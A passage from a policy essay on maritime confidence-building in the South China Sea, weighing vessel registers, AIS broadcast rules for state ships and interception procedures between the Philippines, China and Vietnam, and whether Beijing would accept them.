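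Registers make more sense between countries that do not suspect each other of passing off militia boats as fishing boats. If Vietnam shared the positions its fishing boats report through their monitoring systems, the Philippine Coast Guard could clear those boats from its list of dark vessels without sending anyone to check. The two countries signed a maritime cooperation agreement in 2026. *Will Manila and Hanoi's maritime deal challenge Beijing* (Chen, 2026) reports that experts consider the agreement's value mostly symbolic. Sharing these positions would give it some practical use and would not need China's consent. Vietnam has its own militia, though, so Manila would have to trust Hanoi about a few of the boats.

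#### A duty on state ships to broadcast

Two governments could agree that their coast guard and research ships, which the international AIS rules exempt, would transmit their true identity in disputed waters. Breaches would be easy to find, because the programs that match radar images to AIS signals already list every large ship without a matching signal.

A full duty to broadcast would require Beijing to give up less than Manila, because Chinese cutters often broadcast to show their presence, while Philippine supply missions might prefer to arrive unannounced. A narrower rule would let state ships stay silent but forbid them to broadcast another vessel's identity, which would place almost no burden on either side. It would have covered the cutter that took on a fishing boat's name in 2023. It would also help a classifier more than the full duty would, because false signals lead to confident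 misidentifications, while missing ones only leave the classification uncertain.

| Measure | Whom it would cover | Can the other side see a breach? | What each side gives up | Error it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query before interception | Both coast guards | Yes, from radio recordings | Surprise and a few minutes | Treating a fishing crew as militia |
| Joint review | Both coast guards | Only whether meetings take place | Some pride, and hints about its sensors | Repeating the same false alarm |
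| Vessel registers | State ships and licensed boats | For a hull, yes; for whom it serves, no | China's ability to deny knowing a boat | Confusing one vessel with another |
| No false identities | State ships | Yes, with a photograph or radar image | The option of disguise | Taking a cutter for a fishing boat |

The query and the ban on false identities look the most workable of the four, because both concern things the other side can observe and neither requires a government to admit that it has a militia.

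### Whether a state that gains from ambiguity would agree

Beijing will probably not agree to any of this. Militia boats are useful because they look like fishing boats, and rules that make the difference visible would take away that advantage.

Horowitz and Scharre give a historical example that supports the objection, although they use it for a different purpose. Before the First World War, the law required warships to follow certain procedures before sinking a merchant vessel. A submarine could follow them only by surfacing, which exposed it to attack. Governments tried to keep the rules, but the incentive to break them was too strong, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A militia trawler required to declare itself would have a similar incentive to break the rule.

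There is decent evidence that every government involved wants to avoid an unintended collision. *Beijing, Manila should avoid South China Sea 'miscalculation'* (Shi, 2026) reports that the Chinese and Philippine foreign ministers agreed in July 2026, only days after a fight at Second Thomas Shoal, that their countries should avoid "miscalculation". Marcos said in October that his "greatest fear" was a mistake by a sailor or soldier that "goes out of control". China lost crew members when its own ships collided near Scarborough in August 2025.

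But a state can want to avoid collisions and still want its rival to fear them. Shugart argues that Chinese officials deliberately raise the perception of risk to discourage American operations near China. If Beijing does the same with Manila, a rule that made encounters feel safe would remove some of the pressure they are meant to apply. The shared interest is real, but narrower than the ministers' statements suggest.

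The record of the older agreements fits this narrower reading. They have helped rivals avoid accidents but have done little to stop deliberate pressure. The 1972 agreement made collisions rarer while shouldering continued. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters in 1998 and 2014, but their ships and aircraft have continued to meet dangerously. India and China had several agreements about their disputed border when their troops fought a deadly clash there in 2020. Shugart, Horowitz and Scharre all think the agreements probably kept the death toll down, because the troops fought mostly with fists and clubs instead of guns.

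Agreements can also do harm. Shugart warns that in a crisis one side may treat a violation as grounds for retaliation, which would leave matters worse than if there had been no rule. He adds that negotiations can use up trust, and that Beijing tends to see trust as a condition for verification, while Western governments hope verification will build trust. Beijing would probably reject a proposal that began with inspections or shared software.

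The history of the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) suggests what Beijing will accept. Beijing rejected the text when it sounded binding and accepted it when it was clearly voluntary, and the rules covered signals and maneuvers but not sovereignty. A coast guard version on the same terms would cover the ships that actually meet. It would still exclude the militia unless the rules applied to any vessel a coast guard approaches, however that vessel is classified. This is an argument for copying the collision regulations, which apply in the same way to fishermen and militiamen and so still work when software mistakes one for the other.

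The Philippines could start on its own, because Shugart's first step is a declaration that a country can make without a partner and later suspend. Horowitz and Scharre compare this kind of announcement to telling oncoming traffic which side of the road you will drive on. The Philippine Coast Guard could publish the calls it will make and how long it will wait, for example ten minutes, before blocking a vessel. It could also promise that its ships will never broadcast a false identity. It would lose some surprise, since Chinese captains would know what a Philippine cutter was about to do, but a fishing crew that a program had wrongly flagged would have time to say so.
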